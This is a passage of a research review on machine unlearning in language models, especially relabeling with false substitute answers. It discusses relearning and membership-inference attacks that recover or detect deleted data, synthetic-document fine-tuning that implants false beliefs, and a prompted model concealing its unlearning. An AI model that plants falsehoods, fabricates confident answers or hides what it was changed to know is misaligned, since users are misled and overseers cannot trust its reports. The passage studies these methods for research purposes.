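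Deeb and Roger tried further training. Relearning tests usually have the problem Lynch and colleagues met, that training on the forgotten material teaches it again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. They proceeded as follows:

1. Unlearn all the facts in a set.
2. Train the model on the true answers to four fifths of them, 628 questions.
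3. Test it on the remaining 157, which the attacker never saw.

If the model answers the unseen questions correctly, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

They tested a form of relabeling on Llama-3 8B, among other methods. For each multiple-choice question, they wrote out every incorrect option as a statement and trained the model on all of them. This lowered accuracy less than the other methods did. For this and every other method they tested on knowledge from pre-training, as long as the model had kept its other abilities, accuracy on the unseen questions after the further training was at least 88% of what the original model reached with the same training. Random guessing gets some questions right, so the ratio would stay above zero even if the knowledge were gone, but 88% suggests that little of it was removed.

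Deeb and Roger's relabeling method resembles the half of AltPO that raises the probability of false answers. They didn't test AltPO itself, which also lowers the true answer's probability. But gradient ascent with a retain term lowers it too, and the knowledge still came back after that method. Deeb and Roger also warn that facts a model learned in a separate round of fine-tuning may seem more thoroughly removed than facts from pre-training. AltPO's main results are on TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors that the model learned through such fine-tuning.

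Image classifiers can also stop giving the forgotten answer without a matching change in their internal representations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared unlearned classifiers with models retrained without one class of images. One method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the resulting model's internal representations of those images were less similar to the retrained models' (0.52 on a scale up to 1) than the original model's had been (0.58). Retrained models scored 0.80 against one another.

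A model can also infer an unlearned fact from related ones. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that unlearning aimed at isolated facts overlooks this. For example, a model that still knew Rantzau was the birthplace of a famous medieval historian could work back to Wattenbach, even if the direct answer was well hidden.

### Whether the model comes to believe the substitute

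Research on implanting false facts bears on whether the model believes the replacement answer, "Berlin". In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) say that a model believes an implanted fact to the extent that it uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

Their most successful technique was synthetic document fine-tuning. Another model writes many varied documents, such as articles and textbook pages, as if the false fact were true, and the target model trains on them as it would on ordinary web text. They usually implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 real web pages.

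One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the tests included tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. For most facts, the trained models used the falsehood in such tasks. They also kept to it when another model argued against it over four turns. Telling a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense only slightly lowered the rate of false answers. Models held the false fact much less deeply when it was given in a prompt or edited directly into the weights.

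Plausibility strongly affected whether the model adopted a false claim. It readily adopted a false report about a golfer's career, but it did not fully adopt a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The correct law had not been removed, and the wording of the task determined which version the model used.

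Slocum and colleagues also probed the models' internal representations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe was trained to tell which of the other implanted facts were false, then tested on a new one. It caught most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. They caution that a probe may be detecting quirks of the synthetic text rather than disbelief. Either would be a weakness for unlearning, since an attacker who knew some of the planted answers could train a similar probe to find the rest.

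If these findings carry over to relabeling, a model could more easily come to believe the false claim that Wattenbach was born in Berlin than the claim that Harry Potter is a British actor, because the Berlin claim contradicts much less of what the model knows. The training material also matters, since Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a key reason implanted facts spread to related tasks, and that paraphrases of one text worked less well. AltPO's short answers contradict each other, so a model has no single falsehood to believe. Invented biographies are more like synthetic documents, provided they agree with each other.

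In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to accept any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They measured how often it acted on a new false fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 other facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the trained model abandoned the false fact more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

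They also decoded the model's intermediate activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely when a model processed a false fact that its training documents had implanted. The model with the implanted fact still showed signs of rejecting other false facts, so the training had not made it accept falsehoods in general. The same measurement on a relabeled model would show whether the answer "Berlin" comes with any internal sign of doubt.

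Sutradhar and Roger doubt that behavior alone can establish belief, particularly after training that rewards that behavior. They used such training to stop the model from citing its prompt, and warn that it may have learned only not to mention the source. CiPO raises the same problem because its training text is written to sound sure of the false answer, so a CiPO model's confident reasoning is no evidence that the model believes the answer.

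## False answers spreading to other subjects

One hard-retain question in the WPU benchmark is about the location of Rantzau, the German town where Wattenbach was born. After Sun and colleagues used WHP+ to make Llama-3.1 8B forget Wattenbach, the model answered that Rantzau was a small village in New York State.

The researchers did not intend to change what the model knew about Rantzau. They attribute the change to a substitute passage in which the United States replaced Germany, which would have given the model a false link that it then applied to the town. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the passage and retraining the model.

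WHP+ did modest damage on the hard-retain questions, except on the yes/no ones. Overlap with the true answers on open questions fell from 59.6 to 55.7, and multiple-choice accuracy fell from 76.7% to 73.1%, but yes/no accuracy fell from 45.0% to 24.3%. Random guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, so the model must have been favoring the wrong answer. Unlearning without relabeling can also cause such damage. DF-MCQ, which trains on no false answers, left the model at 37.3% on the yes/no questions and lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 63.2%, a larger drop than WHP+ caused on those questions.

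### How one learned answer leaks into others

Training on a single odd sentence can produce errors like the one about Rantzau. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on short texts with a surprising keyword, such as one that linked joy with the color vermilion. A model trained on that text also used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this effect priming and measured it in separate experiments on 1,320 texts, whose keywords were colors, places, jobs and foods.

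The leak was strongest within a theme. A new fact about a color changed answers about other colors much more than answers about countries or jobs. The leak also depended on how likely the keyword was before training, and there was very little when that probability was above about one in a thousand. The original model would probably have given a very low probability to a nineteenth-century German historian living in New York. If the pattern holds for relabeling, plausible substitutes should leak less than strange ones.

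*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* offers a reason why some facts are affected and others aren't. The researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new places, its accuracy on real facts it had already known fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were random identifiers.

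They explain this by treating the model's memory as a table that pairs a representation of each name, k, with a direction for its answer, u. Learning that the new name n has the answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old name h by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_n, k_h\rangle.$$

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction, and a term in angle brackets is large when its two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the last factor is large for two names that resemble each other. It is close to zero for a random identifier.

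A developer who relabels answers about Stephen King can't choose an isolated name, because King's is already linked to those of other authors. Some interference is therefore likely whatever the substitute answer is. In the same study, an extra loss term that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy cut the damage from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The same term might help with relabeling, but the study didn't test that.

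### Damage to retained knowledge

Ye and colleagues made the most direct comparison of relabeling with other methods. They unlearned famous people from the RWKU benchmark in Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, using seven methods and training only a small set of added parameters. For each method they calculated a "retain cost",

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f},$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the drop in accuracy on questions about the forgotten people and $\Delta_r$ is the drop on questions the model should still answer. They describe the second group as unrelated knowledge, but its 11,379 questions are RWKU's neighbor probes, which cover closely related facts.

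| Method | Retained accuracy, Llama | Retain cost, Llama | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 79% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 73% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 74% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO, preferring refusals | 69% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | 53% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Invented passages with DPO | 41% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Invented passages only | 53% | 1.30 | 1.60 |

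A ratio of 1.30 means that the model lost more of what it should have kept than of what it should have forgotten. Training on invented passages alone, which Ye and colleagues call counterfactual tuning, did about the same damage to Llama as AltPO. The ratio for counterfactual tuning is twice as high because AltPO, which also lowers the probability of the true answer, made the model forget twice as much.

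The ratio assumes that damage grows in proportion to forgetting, but the methods caused very different amounts of forgetting. An earlier experiment by Jin and colleagues avoids this problem because gradient ascent and DPO with invented biographies happened to cause the same amount of forgetting on Llama-3. On the neighbor probes, overlap with the true answers fell from 90.7 out of 100 to 79.0 with gradient ascent and to 55.2 with the invented biographies, a drop three times as large.

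The figures for AltPO may make it look worse than it is. Mekala and colleagues used AltPO with a retain term and saw no loss of model utility, but Ye and colleagues do not mention a retain term when describing their version.

### Substitutes that contradict one another

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the damage to knowledge conflict, meaning inconsistency among the invented texts. Giving Stephen King two false birthplaces, such as Beijing and Tokyo, creates an explicit conflict. In an implicit conflict, the facts are compatible in pairs but not all together. For example, changing King's father and grandfather independently may produce family relationships that cannot all be true.

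Contradictory examples push the model in different directions. Suppose it gives nearly all the probability to Portland, King's real birthplace. An example with "Beijing" raises Beijing's logit and lowers Portland's, and one with "Tokyo" raises Tokyo's and lowers Portland's. The cosine similarity of these two pushes, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, is 0.5 because both lower Portland's logit. Once Portland has lost its probability and the two false answers have half each, the first example raises Beijing's logit and lowers Tokyo's by the same amount, and the second does the reverse. The similarity is now −1, so the pushes cancel out.

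To look for this in a real model, Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3 for 100 steps on invented passages, then calculated the gradient, or direction of parameter change, for each further passage. Nearly half of the pairs of invented passages had gradients with negative similarity, meaning they partly opposed each other, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true biographical passages. They argue that such conflicts make training unstable and change the parameters more than necessary, which harms other knowledge.

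They then built a consistent set of invented passages. A language model extracted a person's attributes, such as birthplace, education and relatives, and replaced them with false values that were consistent with each other. For example, it paired Beijing as the birthplace with China as the country. The model then wrote 500 passages from this false profile, and an automatic text search rejected any that departed from it. In the new set, the average similarity between gradients was 0.69, and almost no pairs had negative similarity.

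Training on mixtures of the two sets gave these results on Llama-3. The last row applies their formula, with the starting accuracies from their first experiment:

| Share of consistent passages | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten people | 0.488 | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.509 | 0.376 |
| Accuracy on retained facts | 0.572 | 0.577 | 0.616 | 0.634 | 0.566 |
| TriviaQA, general trivia questions | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.478 | 0.441 |
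| Retain cost | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of contradictory passages spoils the unlearning, since accuracy on the forgotten people fell only when they removed all the contradictory passages. Accuracy on the retained facts changes more gradually, and a mixture with 10% contradictory passages preserves almost as many of them as the fully consistent set.

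Consistency only partly solved the problem. The best retain cost is still about twice NPO's 0.33, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell slightly. Consistency also took work that suppression and refusal methods don't need, since a developer has to write and check a separate set of passages for each person. In AltPO, consistent answers would probably also make the model more certain of a single falsehood, which the method is designed to avoid.

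### False answers on unrelated questions

The other problem that Ye and colleagues identify is hallucination spillover. They argue that a model trained repeatedly on false answers picks up a general habit of fabrication, much as a model trained to refuse some questions may start to refuse harmless ones. Their definition is a rise in the probability of a wrong answer on an unrelated subject:

$$P\big(f_\theta(q) \neq a^*\big) > P\big(f_{\theta_0}(q) \neq a^*\big),$$

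where q is a question, a* its correct answer, and $f_{\theta_0}$ and $f_\theta$ the model before and after unlearning. They distinguish this from ordinary forgetting, but the formula doesn't, because a model that has simply lost the fact will also be wrong more often.

They measured the effect with HaluEval, a collection of 35,000 examples by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023). The share of responses free of hallucination was as follows:

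| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal training | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO, preferring refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| Invented passages with DPO | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Invented passages only | 0.382 | 0.706 |

On Llama, the three methods that use false answers lost between 25 and 33 points, and the two suppression methods lost about 5. The pattern was less uniform on Mistral, where training on invented passages alone lost 11 points, about the same as DPO with refusals. Ye and colleagues also divide each loss by the amount of forgetting, but the raw rates are a safer guide because two of the ratios for Llama don't follow from their own numbers. They report 1.235 for invented passages alone and 0.499 for invented passages with DPO, but the differences in the raw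 rates give 1.09 and 0.47.

The rates are harder to interpret because HaluEval, as published, tests whether a model can recognize a false answer. For example, the model sees a question about which highway leads to a road in Kentucky, with the answer "U.S. Highway 70" instead of 60, and must judge whether the answer contains a hallucination. Models can do badly at this for reasons unrelated to fabrication. Alpaca, an early open chatbot, scored 6.7% on the question-answering part, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

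Ye and colleagues don't describe how they scored the responses. The high scores of the refusing Llama models suggest that the researchers had the models write answers and counted a refusal as free of hallucination. Ye and colleagues also suspect that these models gained from refusing too much. Scoring this way favors refusal methods over relabeling, but it can't explain the gap between relabeling and suppression unless the suppressed models also refused more often than the relabeled ones.

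### Habit or general damage

General damage is a simpler explanation for the rise in false answers. The methods with the worst HaluEval scores on Llama also lost the most retained knowledge, and a model that has lost facts will make more mistakes. A rough check is possible on Mistral, where three methods did similar damage. Gradient ascent, refusal training and training on invented passages alone lost 24, 25 and 24 points of retained accuracy, and their HaluEval rates fell by 5, 6 and 11 points. The larger fall for invented passages suggests that false training answers have some effect of their own, but the evidence comes from one model and a single random seed.

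Jin and colleagues suspected in 2024 that DPO with invented biographies encourages hallucination by rewarding fabrication. With that method, Llama-3's score on TriviaQA fell from 53.5 to 25.8, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 65.7 to 64.1. Gradient ascent, with the same amount of forgetting, left TriviaQA at 52.5. A model that still chooses the right option but writes the wrong answer seems to have picked up a habit of fabricating, but TriviaQA scores can't show whether it has. Another method in the same experiment, which shifts the model's internal activity and uses no false text, reduced TriviaQA even further, to 17.9. And the score of Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model that started at only 15.1, didn't change after training on invented biographies.

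Fine-tuning can also encourage fabrication when the training answers are true. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that a version of Llama-3.1 8B became much more likely to make up answers to questions it couldn't answer after training on HotpotQA, an ordinary question-answering dataset. Probes trained on the model's internal activity could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so it had retained the distinction but stopped acting on it. Some of the spillover after relabeling might have the same cause, since AltPO also trains the model to give a specific answer to every question.

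The experiment with Bergadena and the random identifiers was partly a test of the habit explanation, that a model learns to make things up simply because training rewards it for answers it doesn't know. If that were right, both kinds of place name should have done equal harm. They didn't, which favors interference between similar names. However, the facts in this experiment were new to the model and didn't contradict anything it had learned.

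The more plainly false answers contradict the facts, the more they seem to affect a model's behavior on other subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the wrong answers into five levels, from nearly right to nonsensical, and used correct answers as a control. In mathematics, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Because the model lost little general ability, this is the best evidence that false training answers can teach a model something general rather than just damage it.

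Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also taught the model single false facts about recent events, using texts that either only asserted the falsehood or described a world in which it was true. The more strongly a model's internal activity still favored the true fact after training, the more misaligned its replies were. The texts that described a coherent world produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. For relabeling, this would make a model that still stores the true answer riskier, and it is another reason to keep the invented material consistent. But they measured misalignment, not the rate of false answers on other subjects, and the plausible substitutes used in relabeling are closer to the mildest level they tested than to the worst.

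False training answers can also make a model less reliable when asked about its own mistakes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 high-school questions, giving the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. They then showed it correct and incorrect answers to new questions, as if it had just written them, and asked it whether each one was correct. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. If a relabeled model gives a false birthplace and a user asks "Are you sure?", its reply might therefore be less reliable than before the relabeling.

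In the full version of their method, the model also practiced admitting the errors. It still gave false answers to 39% of new questions of the same kind, but it judged its own answers correctly 96% of the time. Once the researchers prompted it to reason step by step, it did no worse on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge.

### Separating the explanations

An experiment could separate habit from damage by training copies of one model on matched material. Four groups would be enough:

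1. Invented answers about the people to forget.
2. True answers about the same people, in the same format.
3. Invented answers about people who don't exist, which contradict nothing the model knows.
4. NPO on the people to forget, continued until the model has lost as much retained knowledge as the group with invented answers about them.

The researchers would then ask open and multiple-choice questions about distant subjects that the original model knew, and ask about people who don't exist. They would sort the replies into correct answers, false answers, abstentions and gibberish, so that they didn't count refusals as accurate answers.

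If general damage causes the errors, models trained on invented answers and models trained with NPO should make similar numbers of mistakes in both question formats. If interference is the cause, the errors should mainly concern people and places similar to the forgotten ones, and the planted answers should often reappear, as New York did for Rantzau. If the cause is a habit of fabrication, the model trained on false answers about real people should write false answers on distant subjects but still choose the right option from a list. It should also invent biographies for nonexistent people more often than the model trained on true answers.

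## Arguments for accepting fabricated answers

Even if a developer could stop false answers from spreading to other subjects, the model would still give false answers about the forgotten subject. Researchers who accept these answers base their case on the definition of unlearning, on privacy or on the model's usefulness.

### Fidelity to the retrained model

The argument from the definition has two premises:

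1. Unlearning should produce the model that training without the forget set would have produced.
2. A model trained without the forget set guesses when a user asks about something that only the forget set contained.

If both are true, an unlearned model that guesses is behaving as it should, and the guess isn't a defect.

Yoon and colleagues defend the retraining standard because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what the model ought to know. Somebody has to decide whether a request to "forget Stephen King" covers his life, his novels or the films based on them, but when the request is to delete a list of documents, retraining without them settles what the model would know.

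They accept that a retrained model may invent plausible but false answers because it lacks the evidence, and that a company or its users may not want this. But they call the problem "orthogonal" to unlearning, which removes the influence of certain data and doesn't guarantee accuracy. In their view, false answers are an expected result of removing information, and the relevant test is whether the retrained model would behave the same way. A developer who wants the model to abstain has a separate goal, which needs its own name and tests. Yoon and colleagues don't recommend one goal over the other.

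Results on TOFU are evidence that retrained models guess. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to check the retrained model's answers about authors it had not been trained on, and GPT-4o classed 74% of the answers as hallucinations. When asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents did, the retrained model answered that the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. AltPO's model, which had been trained on false answers, answered that they were an actor and a military officer. A reader couldn't tell from the two replies which model had once been trained on the correct answer.

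### When a retrained model would not guess

A model retrained without the forget set doesn't have to guess if the remaining training data contains the answer. Suppose the forget set is Wattenbach's Wikipedia page, but another page also gives Rantzau as his birthplace. The retrained model would probably answer "Rantzau", so by the fidelity standard the unlearned model would be wrong to answer "Berlin". Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence.

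*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) defines untraining as removing the influence of particular examples, which may change nothing if the model would have learned the same things from other examples. Unlearning a concept should leave the model no better at predicting those examples than a model that never trained on any instance of the concept. The web is full of discussions of Harry Potter, so a model would have to guess who he is only if the whole concept were removed. But nobody can list every document that mentions him. Someone must decide what belongs to the concept, so the fidelity standard loses the advantage that Yoon and colleagues claim for it.

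The other difficulty is that many current assistants decline to answer questions about people they don't recognize. A developer who retrained such an assistant without the text about Wattenbach would also repeat the later fine-tuning that teaches it to decline. The retrained assistant might well answer that it had no information about him.

Results on TOFU can't settle this, because its retrained model may have learned from the other 180 authors to answer every question of this kind. Yuan and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can predict what the ideal retrained model would do, because retraining is too expensive and nobody can find every relevant passage in the training data.

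Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be right even if it is hard to reach. They suggest that developers compare the unlearned model with the best available substitute, such as the last version saved before the model saw the forget set. An easier check would be to ask the original model about invented people who resemble the forgotten ones. If it declined eight out of ten questions, a faithful unlearned model should decline about as often.

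### A guess and a planted falsehood

Even where the retrained model would guess, not every false answer is faithful to it. The definition compares distributions of behavior. One common version, which Yoon and colleagues give as an example, requires for every set of outcomes S that

$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U \in S] + \delta.$$

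U is the outcome for the unlearned model, R is the outcome for the retrained one, and ε and δ are small tolerances.

Suppose retrained models would say Wattenbach was born in Berlin 5% of the time and name various other towns otherwise. If a relabeled model answers "Berlin" 90% of the time, it gives that answer 18 times as often, so with δ = 0, ε must be at least log 18, or about 2.9. With ε = 0.1, it could answer "Berlin" only about 5.5% of the time. Training on one invented answer therefore fails the standard in much the same way as refusing every question.

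A retrained model guesses from its general knowledge and is sometimes right. If it has no clues, it should get a question with two possible answers right about half the time. A model trained on substitutes that always differ from the truth would nearly always be wrong. Yoon and colleagues defend a retrained model's guesses but don't extend that defense to relabeling, which they class as knowledge editing.

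One result favors relabeling. When Liu and colleagues unlearned 20 of the fictitious authors in TOFU, their methods with one replacement name and with 20 had the best forget quality of those they compared. The one-name version came closer to the retrained model because averaging over 20 names gave wrong and correct answers similar probabilities. This put many truth ratios close to 1, while the retrained and one-name models had more extreme ratios.

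By this measure, the version more likely to say that it has no information is less faithful. Liu and colleagues treat the number of names as a setting that can be lowered to match retraining more closely or raised to reduce fabricated answers. But the comparison depends on TOFU's retrained model, and the ranking could reverse if the retrained model were an assistant that declines to answer.

### Other standards of success

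Some researchers reject the retrained model as the standard for unlearning. Yuan and colleagues warn that a model could match it and still expose the developer to litigation. Someone who asked for deletion and then saw a false answer might ask whether unlearning caused it or whether the model makes things up.

They propose a randomly initialized network as the reference instead. Such a network has learned nothing, so it spreads its probability almost evenly over all K tokens in its vocabulary. Their loss pushes the model's prediction $P_t$ at each position towards that even spread, which has the highest possible entropy:

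$$L_{\text{ME}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}\big(P_t \,\|\, \mathcal{U}_K\big).$$

The loss trains the model toward a uniform distribution over tokens, which is the same for every forget set and contains no facts that could leak. However, a model that reached this distribution exactly would pick tokens at random and write nonsense about the forgotten subject. In a test on 20 real people known to Llama-3 8B, with a retain term, the model's score for keeping knowledge of other people fell from 0.61 to 0.49, compared with 0.21 for NPO. Its TriviaQA score fell only from 0.51 to 0.49, while NPO's fell to zero.

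Other researchers want the model to say it doesn't know. Tan and colleagues describe unlearning as a balance between parties with conflicting interests, and one of the two objectives they set for it is to prevent false answers about the forgotten material. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, uses an AI judge to score whether a reply acknowledges that the information is unavailable "rather than guessing".

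Yoon and colleagues would call these policy goals and leave the definition of unlearning unchanged. That reply defends the definition but weakens the argument for accepting fabricated answers. If fidelity doesn't require accuracy, a false answer doesn't show that the deletion failed, but whether a developer should release a model that gives such answers is a separate question.

### Hiding the deletion

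The privacy argument concerns people who want to know what a developer removed:

1. The fact that a developer deleted a subject can itself be sensitive. It may show that the training data included someone's personal information, or that the person asked for its removal.
2. Gibberish or an unusual refusal marks the subject as deleted.
3. A plausible answer looks like the model's answers about other subjects.

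It follows that a false answer may protect the person better than a refusal.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker usually has a text and tries to work out from the model's behavior whether it was in the training data. After unlearning, the attacker tries to tell whether the text was in the forget set or the model never trained on it. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks that use only the unlearned model and others that also use the original. One of them, U-Leak, trains a classifier on the probabilities from both models.

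Mekala and colleagues argue against gibberish answers on privacy grounds, and experiments by Liu and colleagues show how a refusal can look suspicious. Liu and colleagues prompted a model to act as though it had never heard of Benedetto Varchi, with the instruction "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything". When they asked about Montevarchi, an Italian town that the model was supposed to remember, it claimed to have no information and added "*nervous cough*".

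How much a refusal reveals about whether someone was deleted depends on how often the model refuses questions about people who weren't. Suppose the developer has deleted one in every 1,000 little-known people, and the model declines 95% of questions about them. If it declines only 1% of questions about the other little-known people, a refusal raises the chance that a given person was deleted from 0.1% to about 9%. If it declines half of those questions, the chance rises only to about 0.2%. The privacy argument for fabricated answers is strongest for models that answer everything. If an assistant already declines questions about obscure people, abstention hides a deletion fairly well, and a model retrained without the deleted data would probably abstain too.

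In addition, a false answer hides a deletion only from people who don't know the truth. A model that gets Stephen King's profession wrong looks as strange as one that declines to discuss him.

### Detecting the deletion

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested how well a plausible answer conceals a deletion. They used gradient ascent with a retain term to make Llama-2 7B forget a single question and answer, and checked that it then gave a different but plausible answer. An attacker received five questions and had to pick the one the model had unlearned. The *FUMA* results, named after their framework of "forensic" attacks, were as follows when the five questions came from many subjects:

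| What the attacker used | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 20% |
| The answers, read by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 22.7% |
| Size of the gradient for each question | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the added parameters compared with the rest | 99% |

The first three rows support the privacy argument, since reading the answers was barely better than guessing. The last two rows apply to attackers who have the model's weights. The gradient measures how strongly further training on a question would change each parameter. For the forgotten question, it was unusually concentrated in the small set of parameters added during unlearning. One version of the gradient attack found the forgotten question among 2,878 possibilities in 27 of 30 models.

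Deepak and colleagues didn't run these attacks on relabeled models. They attribute the large gradients to gradient ascent, so relabeling might leave weaker traces. But they also say such attacks succeed because unlearning trains many times on very few examples, which is also true of relabeling. The planted answer is another clue, because Sun and colleagues' relabeled model favored the false option from its training passages in multiple-choice questions.

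Attackers without the weights may also be able to detect unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether it had undergone unlearning. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten subject, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. This reveals that a developer removed something, but not what. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that attackers can still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence, and that unlearning can reveal more about those texts.

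An attacker who kept the original model can detect the deletion more easily, because that model answers "Rantzau" and the unlearned one answers "Berlin". *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted data by using the models from before and after unlearning, even when the developer retrained from scratch. No choice of replacement answer can prevent this kind of comparison, although it matters less when the developer never released the original.

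A model can also answer inconsistently when a question is worded differently. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that asking the same questions in another language can change the verdict on whether a model has forgotten something. The main tests used one unlearning method on TOFU's invented authors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to relabeling. If a relabeled model answered "Berlin" in English and "Rantzau" in German, the mismatch would reveal both the deletion and the fact.

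The person whom concealment is meant to protect also can't tell from the reply whether the developer carried out the deletion. Yuan and colleagues add that others may believe and repeat the false answer, and that the person may have to disclose the true facts to correct it.

### Coherent answers as usefulness

Mekala and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should still give sensible answers about a forgotten subject "even if those responses are hallucinated", and they count failure to do so as a loss of utility.

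This is a good argument against gibberish but a weaker one against abstention. Their own measure, forget utility, gives a clear refusal the same full mark as a coherent false answer. Their results for smaller forget sets also show that refusal training can do well on it:

| Authors to forget | 2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget utility, AltPO | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Forget utility, preferring "I don't know" | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
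| Model utility, AltPO | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Model utility, preferring "I don't know" | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

When the task was to forget two authors, the refusal method scored perfectly on them but lost more usefulness elsewhere. The practical argument for accepting false answers is therefore that refusal training is hard to limit to the authors being forgotten.

Yuan and colleagues found a way to contain it better. Ordinary retain terms keep up the probability of the right answer to a retained question, but don't directly stop a refusal from becoming more likely. Their answer preservation loss compares the two:

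$$L_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right).$$

Here x is a question the model should still answer, y is its correct answer and r is a refusal. The loss grows as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the correct answer. In the test on 20 real people, refusal training with an ordinary retain term scored zero for keeping knowledge of other people. Refusal training with answer preservation scored 0.53, against 0.61 before unlearning, and hid the forgotten facts equally well. The TriviaQA score still fell from 0.51 to 0.34, so side effects remained.

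Mekala and colleagues leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" or behave like a retrained model that may hallucinate. They suggest that developers first remove the sensitive knowledge and then adapt the model to whichever behavior they want. To limit misinformation, they propose filtering out answers the model is unsure of.

### Can a filter catch a confident fabrication?

One simple filter would sample ten answers to a question and show one only if at least seven agree.

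Suppose a model has learned five contradictory professions for an author's father and gives each a probability of 0.2. The chance that seven or more of ten samples agree is about 0.4%, so a filter that requires this much agreement would block nearly every fabrication. If the model has learned a single profession and gives it a probability of 0.9, the chance is about 99%, so the filter would almost always let the falsehood through. Consistent invented biographies and CiPO's confident reasoning should both produce the second kind of model.

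AltPO with five alternatives probably falls between these cases. Its average confidence was lower than the retrained model's, but Mekala and colleagues didn't test a filter or report how much the confidence levels for true and false answers overlap. Their measure covers the whole answer, so a filter would have to evaluate the profession itself or compare the meanings of several samples.

Filtering also conflicts with the other two arguments. A model that is less confident than its retrained counterpart matches it less closely, and a filter that blocks answers mainly on deleted subjects produces the telltale refusals that plausible answers were meant to avoid. A filter that checked for the names of forgotten people would catch even confident fabrications, but the developer would have to keep a list of everyone whose data it had deleted. Either filter works only while the developer controls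 the service, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

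## Arguments against fabricated answers

A plausible false answer misinforms the person who reads it, even if it matches a retrained model's output or hides a deletion. Critics argue that such answers are dishonest and can hurt people. The charge of dishonesty depends partly on the kind of falsehood.

### Mistake, confabulation, indifference or lie

Two relabeled models can both give Berlin as Wattenbach's birthplace even if one has lost the true answer, Rantzau, and the other still stores it, as relabeled models often seem to.

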